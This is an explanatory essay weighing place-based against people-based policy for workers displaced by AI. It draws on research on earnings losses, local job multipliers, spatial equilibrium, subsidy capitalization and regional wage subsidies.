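# Should policy for AI job displacement target places or people?

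## Job displacement and the two ways of responding to it

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the work has gone, not because of how the worker performed. It can happen when a plant closes, an employer moves production abroad, or a machine takes over the task. Governments can respond in two broad ways. Place-based policy helps the area that lost the jobs, for example by subsidising new employers or building infrastructure there. People-based policy helps displaced workers with income, training or moving costs, wherever they live or go next. Economists and geographers have argued over the choice since the 1960s, mostly with factories, farms and mines in mind. Artificial intelligence has reopened the argument because it affects office work, which is distributed across regions quite differently from those industries.

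### What displacement costs a worker

People who lose a long-held job usually find another, but it tends to pay less, and the gap lasts. The standard estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which combined thirteen years of quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania with information about each worker's employer. It followed workers who had spent at least six years with one firm and left between 1980 and 1986, while the firm was shrinking to more than 30% below its late-1970s size. Years later, their annual earnings were still about 25% lower than they would have been otherwise. For someone on the sample's median pay, about $23,000 in 1987 dollars, that is a loss of nearly $6,000 a year.

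The three economists had to estimate what workers would have earned without the layoff. Pay began to fall well before the layoff, so a comparison with the last year in the old job would understate the loss. They therefore set their baseline five years before the separation. They also allowed each worker a personal level of pay and, in a second version, a personal growth rate. Without the personal growth rate, layoffs would look more damaging than they are if firms let go the employees whose pay was rising most slowly.

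Workers who found new jobs in similar industries also lost heavily, so obsolete skills cannot fully explain the losses. Jacobson and colleagues attributed them to some feature of the old employment relationship that they could not identify. They also found that the size of the loss depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the worker's former industry and the state of the local labour market, so place affects how much individual workers lose.

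The sample includes only people with some Pennsylvania earnings in every calendar year, but about a fifth of the long-tenured workers who left their firms never had earnings in the state again. Some had retired, some never found work, and some had moved away, so the 25% figure omits both the people who did worst and those who left for a job elsewhere.

Later work shows that job loss hurts some workers much more than others. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) studies workplace closures in Sweden, using a machine-learning method to estimate losses separately for workers with different combinations of traits. On average, annual earnings fell by 24% in the short run, and about a third of that loss remained ten years later. The worst-hit tenth lost almost half their earnings, roughly eight times as much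 as the least-hit tenth. Even among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, average losses ranged from 40% for the most vulnerable tenth to 12% for the least. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and workers in thinly populated areas with high unemployment and few industries also lost more.

Economists at Goldman Sachs think the reason workers lose their jobs affects their later earnings. Their research, described in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), followed more than 20,000 Americans. The real earnings of those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs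 had also reduced the market value of their skills.

Besides reducing pay, displacement can shorten workers' lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to Social Security death records. Among men with long tenure, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50–100% higher than expected without displacement. Twenty years later, it was still 10–15% higher. If the increase lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0–1.5 years of life expectancy. Because firms may dismiss their sickest employees first, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole workforces, including workers who stayed, and the pattern held.

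Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that the fall in average earnings can account for 50–75% of the long-run rise in mortality, which suggests that replacing lost income might protect health as well as living standards. They do not claim that the link between earnings and mortality is causal. They also warn that their estimates may be somewhat high for the typical displaced worker because Pennsylvania was in a severe recession in the early 1980s. European studies of job loss and mortality disagree with one another.

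### How the loss spreads to neighbours

A laid-off worker spends less at the bakery and the garage, and some of the people who work there lose their jobs too. Economists measure this with the local multiplier, which is the number of other local jobs gained or lost for each job gained or lost at a business that sells outside the area. If a factory that sells nationwide closes and lays off 1,000 people, then with a multiplier of 0.5, local shops and services lose another 500 jobs, for a total loss of 1,500.

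The 0.5 figure is the US estimate in Osman and Kemeny's *Local job multipliers revisited* (2022). Estimates have come down over time. The economist Enrico Moretti's 2010 study of US cities implied about 1.6, and van Dijk reworked it in *Local Employment Multipliers in U.S. cities* and got 1.02. In the example, the extra losses would be about 1,600 jobs using Moretti's figure and about 1,000 using van Dijk's, so the case for saving a factory depends a good deal on which estimate one accepts. Bartik and Sotherland's *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (2019) divides total jobs by initial jobs, so it would report a multiplier of 0.5 as 1.5.

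"Local" also needs a boundary. US researchers often use the commuting zone, a group of counties where most residents both live and work. In *How place-based policies can help American workers thrive*, Bartik (2024) splits commuting zones that cross state lines, ranks the resulting areas by the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, and classes the bottom tenth as severely distressed.

Most multiplier estimates are based on job gains, but there is good German evidence on job losses. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) compared districts where a very large employer had cut at least 500 jobs with districts that had a similar mix of industries. The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs. Four years later the district had lost more than 3,000, about 35% of them at other firms. The multiplier for local shops and services was about 0.4, close to the American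 0.5. But the heaviest losses among the other firms were in the same broad industry as the plant that had made the cuts. Lost spending cannot explain this pattern, which looks more like the effect of losing nearby suppliers, customers and skilled workers.

Not every layoff does this. *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, also using German data, finds that employers in the same municipality absorbed about a quarter of the direct job loss within a year, most of them within a kilometre of the site. The two results may be compatible. Gathmann and colleagues studied "flagship" firms, which averaged some 8,000 workers and paid well above the local norm, and they attribute the lack of spillovers in earlier studies to smaller shocks at more ordinary firms. If they are right, one large closure does more harm to its neighbours than a similar number of jobs lost a few at a time across a city.

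When a local industry declines, falling tax revenue can also harm residents who never worked in it. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, examined US areas whose industries faced rising competition from Chinese imports. House prices and business activity fell there relative to other areas. American local governments rely largely on property and sales taxes, so their revenue and capacity to provide public services fell too. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) redid the analysis in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, and the results generally held up.

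### Two kinds of policy and three aims

The two kinds of policy differ in their rules for who qualifies. *Place-based v. Person-based Economic Development Strategies* distinguishes place-based programmes, where eligibility depends on location, from person-based ones, which are directed toward individuals.

The United States tried both approaches after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the early 1990s. Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme of income support and retraining for workers who lose jobs to trade, to people whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. It also set up a Community Adjustment and Investment Program, which offered loans, loan guarantees and grants in counties with NAFTA-related job losses. A machinist laid off in one of those counties could move to another state and still draw on TAA. The county programme couldn't help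 the machinist after the move, but it could help a business that hired the machinist's former neighbours. Neither programme was generous. According to the think tank Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the county programme received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to begin paying out.

Some schemes have features of both approaches. Enterprise zones, which the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *People or Place?* (2008) lists among the popular forms of local development, give tax breaks and training subsidies to employers and residents who locate in specific neighbourhoods. Individuals may receive the money, but only if they live in the right place, so enterprise zones are place-based by the eligibility test. The people-based alternative is portable support, which a displaced worker keeps after changing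 employer, occupation or region.

Much of the disagreement over these programmes comes from people judging them against different aims. One aim is to compensate workers for some of what they lost. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that a government could tax the winners from lower tariffs and pay the losers, leaving nobody worse off. Another is adjustment, or getting people back into decent work. When President Kennedy proposed TAA he said "the accent is on 'adjustment' more than 'assistance'", and many later evaluators accordingly judged it by participants' earnings and employment. A third is to keep a community going, with its schools, its clubs and enough taxpayers to fund them.

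A programme can succeed at one of these goals and fail at another, so whether it worked depends on the goal. A cheque compensates a 61-year-old steelworker for a lost job but does not lead to a new one. A relocation grant may get a 30-year-old back to work quickly, but the town loses a household. A subsidised warehouse may keep the town's shops open while newcomers fill most of the warehouse jobs.

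### "Place prosperity" and "people prosperity"

The contrast between "place prosperity" and "people prosperity" comes from Louis Winnick, who argued in 1966 that Washington should pursue the welfare of people. He was criticising pork-barrel politics, the practice of spending national money on local projects to win votes. McCann (2023), in *How Have Place-Based Policies Evolved to Date*, separates a local and a national strand in the argument. Locally, Winnick thought aid to a depressed area would go "as readily into the pockets of the least needful" as to those in need. Nationally, he thought it would shift jobs around the country more than it created new ones, and would discourage workers from moving to regions where they would be more productive. But he also thought the federal government did too little to compensate the losers when it favoured some places at the expense of others. He wanted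 it to do so openly, so that everyone could see the full cost.

McCann, a defender of place-based policy, complains that Winnick offered no serious evidence for any of this. That seems fair, but the idea spread anyway. In 1980 and 1981, a commission set up under President Jimmy Carter recommended that policy concentrate on helping people follow jobs, and the Reagan administration used its reports to justify abolishing many federal programmes for local economic development.

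In *'Place Prosperity vs People Prosperity' Revisited* (1992), the economist Roger Bolton separated two conflicts that the slogan had combined. The first is a conflict of ideals, over whether to improve the lives of deserving people as individuals, wherever they are, or of groups of deserving people who live near one another. The second is a practical choice between paying people directly or subsidising their departure from a declining region, and spending on infrastructure, private capital and training suited to what the region already does well. Winnick's conclusion follows only if the practical conflict is real, meaning that it is hard to help people efficiently on condition that they stay in a failing place. Winnick took this for granted, but Bolton thought the assumption needed support.

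Bolton also thought the popular version of the debate, "jobs to people or people to jobs", was too narrow because it leaves out people outside the labour force, such as pensioners and children in a shrinking town. He added a "sense of place" to the debate, which he treated as a kind of intangible capital that residents build up together and that migration can deplete.

McCann calls the distinction between helping places and helping people "almost entirely illusory", because people's prospects and the condition of their surroundings are too entangled to separate. This is persuasive as a description of how people's lives go, and the Swedish and Pennsylvanian findings on local labour markets support it. But the distinction still matters for eligibility rules, which have to determine whether a worker who moves away keeps the support.

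### Why AI has brought the question back

Estimates of how much work AI could affect start from AI exposure, the share of a job's or an area's work that AI can do or is already used for. One well-known measure counts a task as exposed if a model of GPT-4's class could double a worker's productivity at it. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so such measures now understate what AI can do. They are also not forecasts of job loss. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) suggests that exposure may often be necessary for AI to displace a worker, but is not sufficient. AI may instead help an exposed worker get more done, or lower the price of the work and bring in more customers.

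Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace 6–7% of US workers over a decade. The exposed jobs are disproportionately well paid and held by people with education beyond high school. That is somewhat reassuring, because among people displaced by earlier technologies, the young, the college-educated and city dwellers had cumulative losses about half as large as everyone else's. But they recovered partly by moving up into more analytical work, which AI now affects too.

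TAA has been closed to new applicants since 2022, but officials, members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to it as a model. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official who wrote the Equitable Growth paper, wants a higher minimum level of support for all displaced workers, whatever caused their job loss. He also wants place-based programmes, even if the jobs lost to AI turn out to be geographically scattered. Others would set different priorities.

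Whether policy should target places or people depends on five questions of fact. The first is whether displaced workers move. If they do, portable support can help them reach better labour markets; if they stay, help has to reach them where they live. The second is whether they recover when their region does, since a town can regain its old number of jobs while other people fill them. The third is how much regional aid achieves, which analysts usually express as cost per job, meaning public spending divided by the number of jobs that would not exist without it. The fourth is how well portable support has worked, including how many eligible workers ever receive it. The fifth is where the AI losses fall. Losing thousands of jobs in one mill town is a different problem from losing the same number across a thousand offices in a dozen cities, even if each worker's loss is the same.

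## The case for helping people wherever they live

Economists who would rather help people directly usually accept that some regions are much poorer than others, but they doubt that this is a good reason to send money to the poorer regions. Glaeser and Gottlieb's *The Economics of Place-Making Policies* (2008) sets out the theory behind that doubt. The World Bank's 2009 World Development Report, *Reshaping Economic Geography*, turns similar ideas into advice for governments. Writers on regional policy call this school "space-blind" because it favours taxes, benefits and public services that follow the same rules everywhere.

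### Spatial equilibrium

Spatial equilibrium is the state in which no one gains by moving, because differences in wages, rents and amenities, such as a mild climate or safe streets, offset one another across places. Glaeser and Gottlieb derive it from three assumptions. Firms hire until the last worker adds only as much value as the wage. Builders build houses until the price equals the cost of building, including land. Moving is easy enough that similar people end up equally well off wherever they live.

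Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year in one town and $42,000 in another. If rent is only $5,000 higher in the first town, a worker gains $3,000 by moving there. As people move, rents rise in the first town and fall in the second until the rent gap reaches $8,000. If people value better weather in the second town at $2,000 a year, they stop moving when the gap reaches $6,000. Either way, low wages in the second town don't make its residents worse off than similar people elsewhere, because lower rent and any advantage in weather make up the difference. Glaeser and Gottlieb conclude that there is no special case for redistributing to poor places.

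Higher housing costs offset much of the extra income in richer American metropolitan areas. Across these areas, each extra dollar of income per head went with nearly ten dollars more on the price of a house. If owning a house costs about ten cents a year for every dollar of its value, housing absorbs nearly all of the extra income. In the 2000 census, the median family income was about $81,000 in San Jose, California, where the median house cost $442,000, and $26,000 in McAllen, Texas, where it cost $52,000. At ten cents on the dollar, housing takes up about $39,000 of that $55,000 income gap. Part of the rest reflects who lives in each city, since schooling and other personal traits explain about half the variation in wages between metropolitan areas. People did not flock to richer areas between 1980 and 2000, and residents of poorer areas were no less likely to call themselves happy.

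Glaeser and Gottlieb say only that these facts are compatible with spatial equilibrium. Nobody can measure what people would pay for every amenity, so a defender of the theory can always attribute an unexplained gap to amenities, which makes the theory hard to refute. Glaeser and Gottlieb also apply the theory only to the medium and long run. After a shock, incomes fall before housing costs do, so a worker who has just lost a job has less income but not yet lower housing costs. When house prices do fall, homeowners lose wealth.

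Incomes in rich and poor metropolitan areas hardly converged in the 1980s and 1990s. Glaeser and Gottlieb take this as a sign of equilibrium, because otherwise workers would have moved to high-income areas and firms away from them until the gap closed. McCann instead treats the end of convergence across rich countries as a reason for regional policy, because markets did not correct the gaps as the older theory had assumed. Many economists have moved towards McCann's view, and CityLab (2019) reported that growing inequality between places and the resulting populist backlash had persuaded them to support aid for declining areas.

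### Who ends up with a local subsidy

If people move towards higher pay, they will also move towards a subsidy, raising local land prices and rents. Because of this effect, called capitalization, Glaeser and Gottlieb expect property owners to gain most from aid to poor places. Economists on both sides of the debate reason this way. Kline and Moretti (2014) built a simple spatial equilibrium model in *People, Places, and Public Policy* to study who benefits from local aid and whether the national gains exceed the costs.

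A still simpler model shows how the split between tenants and landlords comes about. A town pays every resident a subsidy *s* each year, and rent rises by *r*, so a tenant is better off by *s − r*. Let *m* be the percentage by which population grows for each $1,000 of that net gain, and *k* the percentage by which the supply of housing grows for each $1,000 rise in yearly rent. Everyone needs somewhere to live, so the two kinds of growth must match:

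*m(s − r) = kr*, which gives *r = s × m/(m + k)*.

A $1,000 subsidy raises rent by $750 if people are mobile (*m* = 3, *k* = 1). Landlords get that $750, tenants keep $250, and the town grows by 0.75%. If people are more attached to where they live (*m* = 0.5, *k* = 1), rent rises by $333, a third of the subsidy. Under strict spatial equilibrium, *m* is infinite and rent rises by the full amount of the subsidy, which is Glaeser and Gottlieb's result.

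If a $1,000 subsidy raises rent by $750, a displaced worker who rents keeps $250 of it. If the town gives the subsidy only to people in work, a retired neighbour who rents pays the extra $750 and receives nothing.

A displaced worker who owns a house does far better than one who rents, because the owner loses none of the $1,000 to higher rent and the house gains value. At Glaeser and Gottlieb's ten-to-one ratio, an extra $750 a year in rent would add about $7,500 to its price, provided buyers expect the subsidy to last. The owner can sell the house and take that gain elsewhere, so capitalization makes local aid partly portable, but only for people who own property.

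A $1,000 payment that follows the displaced worker avoids most of this. Workers can get it wherever they live, so it gives outsiders no reason to move to a particular town and bid up the rent.

### The other arguments against regional aid

Even if a local subsidy doesn't raise property prices, it reaches many people who never lost a job. In a town of 20,000 where 1,000 workers have been laid off, paying every resident $1,000 would cost $20 million, of which the displaced workers would receive $1 million. The same budget would give each displaced worker $20,000. Subsidies to employers can also miss displaced workers because, as Glaeser and Gottlieb point out, a firm that comes for the subsidy may hire newcomers.

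Paying displaced workers directly still sends more money to the places that lose more jobs. If each of those 1,000 workers draws $20,000 from a national scheme, $20 million arrives in the town without any official having selected it for aid. The World Bank calls such policies the "bedrock" of any effort to integrate rich and poor regions. Its best example is France, where production became more concentrated while disposable incomes in different regions drew closer. It credits progressive income tax, social security and unemployment benefits for the narrowing in incomes. It also shows that federal income tax narrowed the gap between rich and poor American states, but that comparison covers only the top-earning 1% in each state, so it reveals little about laid-off workers.

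Some examples support Winnick's objection that regional aid discourages people from moving. The World Bank cites Russia, where subsidies were still keeping millions of people in the cold, isolated northeast, far from the growing cities of the west. Glaeser and Gottlieb ask why the federal government spent more than $100 billion after Hurricane Katrina to bring people back to New Orleans, which had offered few economic opportunities before the storm. But people also had other reasons to return, which count only as amenities in the theory.

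Critics also still repeat Winnick's charge that aid mostly moves jobs around. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has published an article asking why a government should "bribe" companies to leave New York or Silicon Valley for somewhere less productive. The usual answer is that firms and workers become more productive when they cluster together, an effect economists call agglomeration. Glaeser and Gottlieb accept that this happens but not that it justifies the subsidies. A firm drawn to a declining town leaves some other town, which loses the same kind of benefit, so the country gains only if the firm helps its new neighbours more than it helped its old ones. They found little evidence that the effect is stronger in small cities than in large ones. Their argument rests on what economists don't know, as they more or less admit. Some places may well deserve a subsidy, but economists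 can't tell a government which ones.

Politicians have to choose which places get help, and they have reasons to spread the money thinly. Congress gave the Appalachian Regional Commission, the federal agency set up in the 1960s to develop the Appalachian mountains, a territory running from Mississippi to New York. Including so many states helped win votes, but the commission's $13 billion over its first thirty years came to about $20 a year for each of the region's 22 million residents. The Model Cities programme of the same period began with 75 cities, but political pressure raised the number to 150, which cut the money for each. People-based programmes also have political troubles, as the closure of Trade Adjustment Assistance to new applicants shows.

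The World Bank (2009) supports targeted aid for some poor regions, so it is less absolute than its critics sometimes suggest. Its incentives chapter does tell governments to "let markets pick the place". It offers South Korea as a success, because the government backed industrial cities that private firms also wanted. It warns against the approach taken in India, where officials refused licences for new industry near the big cities for more than thirty years. Few of the backward districts they hoped to help became industrial centres. But the World Bank's rule of thumb is that governments should use more kinds of policy where a region faces more obstacles. National institutions are enough where the only problem is distance from prosperous areas. Governments should add roads and other connections where the poor region is also densely populated, and targeted aid where language, religion or caste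 also keeps people from leaving, as in parts of northern India.

In *Economic geographers and the limelight* (2010), the geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose praises this flexibility and the report's account of how development concentrates, but disputes its treatment of institutions and its preference for spatially blind policies. The rule of thumb itself makes an important exception by recommending local aid where people find it hard to move.

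### When people stay and houses outlast the jobs

In the capitalization model, people who find it hard to move, for reasons such as family, friends, a spouse's job or affection for a place, have a low *m*, so landlords capture less of the aid. Glaeser and Gottlieb note that in their own model, moving money to poorer places would raise welfare if population stayed fixed, because an extra dollar is worth more to people with less. The theoretical case against local aid is weaker if most displaced workers stay where they are, which is an empirical question.

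It regains some of that force in a shrinking town, because of *k*. The examples so far assumed that builders respond when rents rise, but Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) explain in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* why they may not. Houses go up quickly and last for decades. Higher demand brings new houses if prices are at or above the cost of building. Below that, nobody builds, but the old houses remain. In at least a quarter of the 102 cities in their 1980 data, the median house was worth well under the roughly $98,000 (in 2000 dollars) that a modest new one would have cost.

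Glaeser and Gyourko followed 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000. In cities that lost people, each 1% fall in population over a decade was associated with a 1.8% fall in house prices. In cities that grew, each 1% rise was associated with a price rise of only 0.23%. These are correlations, as they note, but the difference was just as marked over the full thirty years, which suggests that it does not fade quickly.

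So *k* may be close to zero in a town that has lost its main employer. A modest subsidy there will not lead to new building, because house prices would first have to rise back to the cost of construction. With *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.1, landlords receive 83% of the money even though few people move.

Glaeser and Gyourko's model puts one person in every house, but declining cities often have many vacant homes. A landlord can't charge much more while there are decent empty houses on the same street, so *k* is high until those houses fill up. If the empty houses are derelict, *k* is near zero. The table shows what happens to a $1,000 subsidy in each case, using illustrative values of *m* and *k*.

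| Town | *m* | *k* | Rent rise | Tenant keeps | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile people, builders respond | 3 | 1 | $750 | $250 | 0.75% |
| Attached people, builders respond | 0.5 | 1 | $333 | $667 | 0.33% |
| Attached people, no building | 0.5 | 0.1 | $833 | $167 | 0.08% |
| Attached people, many habitable empty homes | 0.5 | 5 | $91 | $909 | 0.45% |

Two objections to regional aid, that landlords capture the subsidy and that it traps people in declining towns, are in tension. Where a town has almost no spare housing, landlords take nearly all of the subsidy, but it can hardly be trapping anyone. Where housing is plentiful, the subsidy does keep people in town, but they also keep most of the money. A critic who makes both objections about the same declining town needs to explain what its housing market looks like.

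When a town loses jobs, demand for housing falls, and because houses are durable, this mainly lowers prices. Lower rents cushion displaced workers who rent. Those who own their homes lose much of the house's value as well as their job, and the money from selling buys very little in a city with work. Portable support that replaces only earnings doesn't cover the lost house value. Local aid that raises house prices restores some of it, but for every owner in town, including those who kept their jobs.

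Supporters of people-based policy can fairly reply that low mobility weakens their objection to local aid but gives local aid no advantage over direct payments as compensation. A displaced worker who never leaves can receive a national benefit at home, and no landlord gains from it just because the worker lives there. A government could also compensate homeowners directly for lost house value. Supporters can also point out that the theory concerns the long run. A 55-year-old may never leave, but that worker's children will choose where to start their careers, so *m* is probably higher over twenty years than over two.

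The reply is weaker on adjustment, because a payment does not create a job. Glaeser and Gottlieb would make it easier for people to move to places that have jobs, which requires housing there. Many of the most productive American cities restrict building, so *k* is low in those cities as well, and newcomers bid up the rent. The national place-based policy Glaeser and Gottlieb find most promising therefore targets prosperous areas, with federal rewards for communities in expensive regions that allow more housing. This would help workers who are willing to move, but those who stay would have income support and still no job.

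## The case for rebuilding the places that lose jobs

Edward Glaeser came to think, like some other economists, that joblessness is a worse problem than low pay. In 2008, Glaeser and Gottlieb saw no special case for sending money to poor places. But in *Jobs for the Heartland* (2018), Austin, Glaeser and Summers proposed larger subsidies for work in the parts of the United States where joblessness is highest.

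Supporters of place-based policy make four main arguments. An extra job does more good where many people lack one. Job losses concentrated in one area also hurt people there who never lost a job. When employers leave, the tax base shrinks, which drives out more employers. And looking at where people live identifies need that income records miss. For each argument, defenders of aid that follows the person can ask whether such aid would do as well.

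### What changed between 2008 and 2018

For most of the twentieth century, poor American states were catching up with rich ones, and people left areas where jobs were scarce. At least 6% of Americans moved to another county each year between 1950 and 1992, but no more than 3.9% did in any year from 2008 to 2016. Joblessness also became more persistent. A state's unemployment rate in 1975 barely predicted its rate in 1985, but across 538 census areas, the share of men aged 25 to 54 without a job in 1980 closely predicted the share in 2010 (a correlation of 0.80). These two comparisons use different measures and areas, so they probably overstate the change in persistence.

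Glaeser and Gottlieb took the end of income convergence as a sign of spatial equilibrium. Austin and colleagues treat it as a reason to reconsider regional aid, largely because they focus on joblessness instead of income. In 1972 Robert Hall found that unemployment was slightly higher in cities with higher wages, which fits the equilibrium theory because better pay made up for the greater risk of being out of work. Today joblessness is highest where incomes are lowest, so pay no longer compensates for it. In 2016 over 35% of men aged 25 to 54 had no job in Flint, Michigan, compared with 5% in Alexandria, Virginia. Men without work are also far more likely than low-paid workers to say they are dissatisfied with their lives.

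Glaeser and his co-authors still think economists know too little about the benefits of clustering to say whether moving firms from Los Angeles to Kentucky would help the country. When they presented the paper, David Autor, an economist known for studying trade and automation, wanted a theory of why struggling places had become so much worse over the previous thirty years. The paper gives facts about the decline but does not fully explain it.

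### An extra job does more where more people lack one

Austin and colleagues argue that if a dollar spent on jobs puts more people to work in West Virginia than in San Francisco, a government should spend more of its jobs budget in West Virginia, just as police departments send more patrols to the streets with the most crime. They accept that a dollar could instead do less where joblessness is high, because social problems may leave fewer people ready to take a job or employers may hardly respond to a subsidy. They ran three tests to find out which is true.

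The first used a Bartik shock, named after Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, a research organisation in Michigan. A Bartik shock predicts an area's job growth from how its industries are doing in the rest of the country. If car plants elsewhere are hiring, an area with many car plants should gain jobs. By this estimate, the same predicted growth reduced joblessness about 30% more in an area where 20% of men were out of work than in one where 10% were.

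In the second test, Chinese imports raised joblessness about 70% more in the tenth of commuting zones where it was already highest, though the margin of error was wide. In the third test, over one year, extra military spending reduced joblessness much more in the quarter of states with the highest rates, but over two or three years the difference was too small or too imprecise to rely on.

They also estimated how employment responds to wages. A 10% rise in the pay of low-wage men increased the share of men in work by about 0.5% in Wyoming, which had the lowest joblessness in 1980, and by 2.6% in West Virginia, which had the highest. When they controlled for lasting differences between states, the figures were 2% and 4.8%, which narrows the gap from about fivefold to less than two and a half times.

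Austin and colleagues call their results "far from definitive", and that seems right. Hall, who commented on the paper, pointed out that the Bartik method works only if an area's original mix of industries is unrelated to other causes of joblessness, and that Austin and colleagues never argue that it is. The import test also measures only the effect of losing jobs, and a new employer may not put as many people back to work as a closure put out of work.

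### Subsidies that vary by region

To set the size of a subsidy, Austin and colleagues first estimate what a man's joblessness costs other people. A jobless man costs taxpayers about $4,000 a year more than a man in a low-wage job, with $3,200 in extra benefits and $800 in lost tax. Family members lose another $2,900 on average, mainly because about a quarter of jobless men live with their parents. The total of $6,900 is about 36% of a low-wage worker's earnings.

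Let *s* be the subsidy as a share of the wage, *ε* the response of employment to wages, and *c* the cost of joblessness to others as a share of the wage. Let *γ* measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The best subsidy then satisfies:

*(1 + s)^(−γ) = 1 − ε(c − s)*

The left side is the value of one more dollar to a worker who receives the subsidy, compared with its value to a worker who receives none. The right side is what that dollar costs everyone else, after subtracting the savings from drawing people into work. If nobody responds to the subsidy, *ε* is zero, each extra dollar costs everyone else a full dollar, and the best subsidy is zero.

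With *γ* = 1 and *c* = 0.363, the best subsidy is 8% of the wage in West Virginia and about 2% in Wyoming. For a $20,000 job, that is $1,600 a year in West Virginia and roughly $350 in Wyoming. The West Virginia figure rises to 14% if *γ* is 0.5 and falls below 5% if it is 2, and economists disagree about *γ*. The formula also leaves out migration, higher rents and the chance that employers would cut wages once the subsidy was in place. Austin and colleagues describe the calculations as thought experiments.

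They favor an hourly wage subsidy, perhaps paid through employers, with higher rates in distressed areas. The main American work subsidy, the Earned Income Tax Credit, gives very little to people without children, and most jobless men have no child at home. They would also let low-paid workers in those areas keep more of their food and housing benefits, so that each extra dollar of earnings reduces those benefits by 20 cents instead of 30. If the higher subsidies attracted too many newcomers, the government could cut other benefits in the same region to hold total spending constant. That would also keep rents down, but it would hurt residents who still couldn't find work.

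The obvious people-based alternative is a national subsidy at a single rate. It would favour distressed areas a little, because a fixed sum buys more where prices are low, as the economist Hilary Hoynes noted at the same meeting. But it would spend just as much per worker in places where it has little effect. The regional version is place-based by the eligibility test, since a worker who moved from West Virginia to Wyoming would lose most of the subsidy. Alice Rivlin, a former federal budget director, instead described it as aid to individuals that varies with where they live.

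Some of the objections were political. Gregory Mankiw pointed out that women's employment responds more to pay than men's does, so the same reasoning would justify taxing women less, which many people would think unfair. Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, said he had tried to work out which places to target and given up. He added that places chosen in the early 1990s still had their special status decades later.

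Bartik is more willing to subsidise employers and local development directly. People look for work in local markets, which differ greatly even within a state. In Fresno County, California, 71% of people aged 25 to 54 have jobs, compared with 85% in San Francisco. Bartik (2020) argues in *Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities* that the most persuasive reason for local jobs policy is to raise long-term employment in distressed areas. But he says that state and local governments spend almost $50 billion a year on business incentives without aiming them at such areas, and at a high cost per job. His argument therefore supports a policy quite different from the one most American states have.

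### Harm to people who never lost a job

When a big employer closes, the harm spreads well beyond its former staff, as the German evidence on mass layoffs showed. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Bartik listed effects on families and communities, including higher crime. Support for displaced workers usually requires a layoff notice, so it tends to miss the shopkeeper whose customers have left and the school-leaver who would have joined the plant.

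Austin and colleagues add that joblessness may spread. They cite Giorgio Topa's study of Chicago neighbourhoods, where the pattern of unemployment suggested that one person's unemployment makes a neighbour's more likely. People may hear of fewer openings, or feel less pressure to find work, when many of their neighbours are unemployed. They also cite a study by Andrew Clark, which found that unemployed people are much more satisfied with their lives when unemployment is common among their peers, and that those most upset by unemployment are the most likely to find work later. Mass joblessness may therefore be easier to bear and so last longer.

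Individual aid can prevent some of this harm. Income support lets a laid-off worker keep spending at local shops, and a worker who finds a job in another city no longer needs support from taxpayers or parents. The harm justifies aid to places only if it grows faster than the number of jobless people, so that 1,000 jobless people in one town cause more harm than 100 in each of ten towns. Topa's findings and the German ones suggest that it does, but they don't show how much extra a government should spend on the town.

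### Falling tax revenue and departing employers

Declining towns can get stuck in what the economist Robert Gordon, also at the Brookings meeting, called a "fiscal death spiral", which he blamed on pension promises that towns had not set aside money to pay. Suppose a town has 10,000 households, each paying $2,000 a year in local tax. It collects $20 million and spends $8 million on pensions and old debts, leaving $12 million, or $1,200 per household, for schools, police and roads.

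If 2,000 households leave, the town collects $16 million and still owes the $8 million, so it can spend only $1,000 on services for each remaining household. To keep spending $1,200, it would have to raise each tax bill to $2,200. Either way, residents get less for their taxes than before, so more households and firms leave, and fewer taxpayers remain to cover the same debts. When one employer leaves, others may follow because they have lost a nearby supplier or customer.

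Portable support could make this worse. The more it helps workers move, the fewer people remain to pay for the town's pensions and schools. This is a strong argument against relying on portable support alone, although the evidence is incomplete. Feler and Senses showed that import competition reduced local revenue and the capacity to provide services. It is less clear how many firms and residents leave because services have got worse.

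A national government could also break the spiral without trying to bring jobs back. It could take over the old pension debts, or give every local government enough money to provide a basic standard of service. Advocates of space-blind policy accept this kind of spending, but the United States does little of it. Tracy Gordon, another economist at the meeting, said that federal grants to state and local governments bear almost no relation to how much those governments can raise on their own.

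Europeans have argued more strongly for development policy itself. The European Commission asked Fabrizio Barca, an official at Italy's finance ministry, to review its cohesion policy, the EU's large programme of spending on poorer regions. In *An Agenda for a Reformed Cohesion Policy*, Barca (2009) recommended a place-based strategy with economic and social aims. He argued that some places persistently waste their potential or exclude part of their population, and that local leaders may be unable or unwilling to fix this. He therefore wanted outsiders to fund a mix of services suited to the place and press local institutions to change.

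Barca did not see this as compensation. In *Selected Issues from "An Agenda for a Reformed Cohesion Policy"* (2009), slides for a seminar in Vienna, he listed "financial redistribution" among the misconceptions that had weakened support for the policy. This gives him an answer to those who would rather help people directly. A household can pay its rent with a cheque, but it can't buy a technical college, a bus route to the industrial estate or a competent town council. His case was also political, because he thought the EU's legitimacy depended on making a concrete difference to citizens' lives (Institut Delors, 2018).

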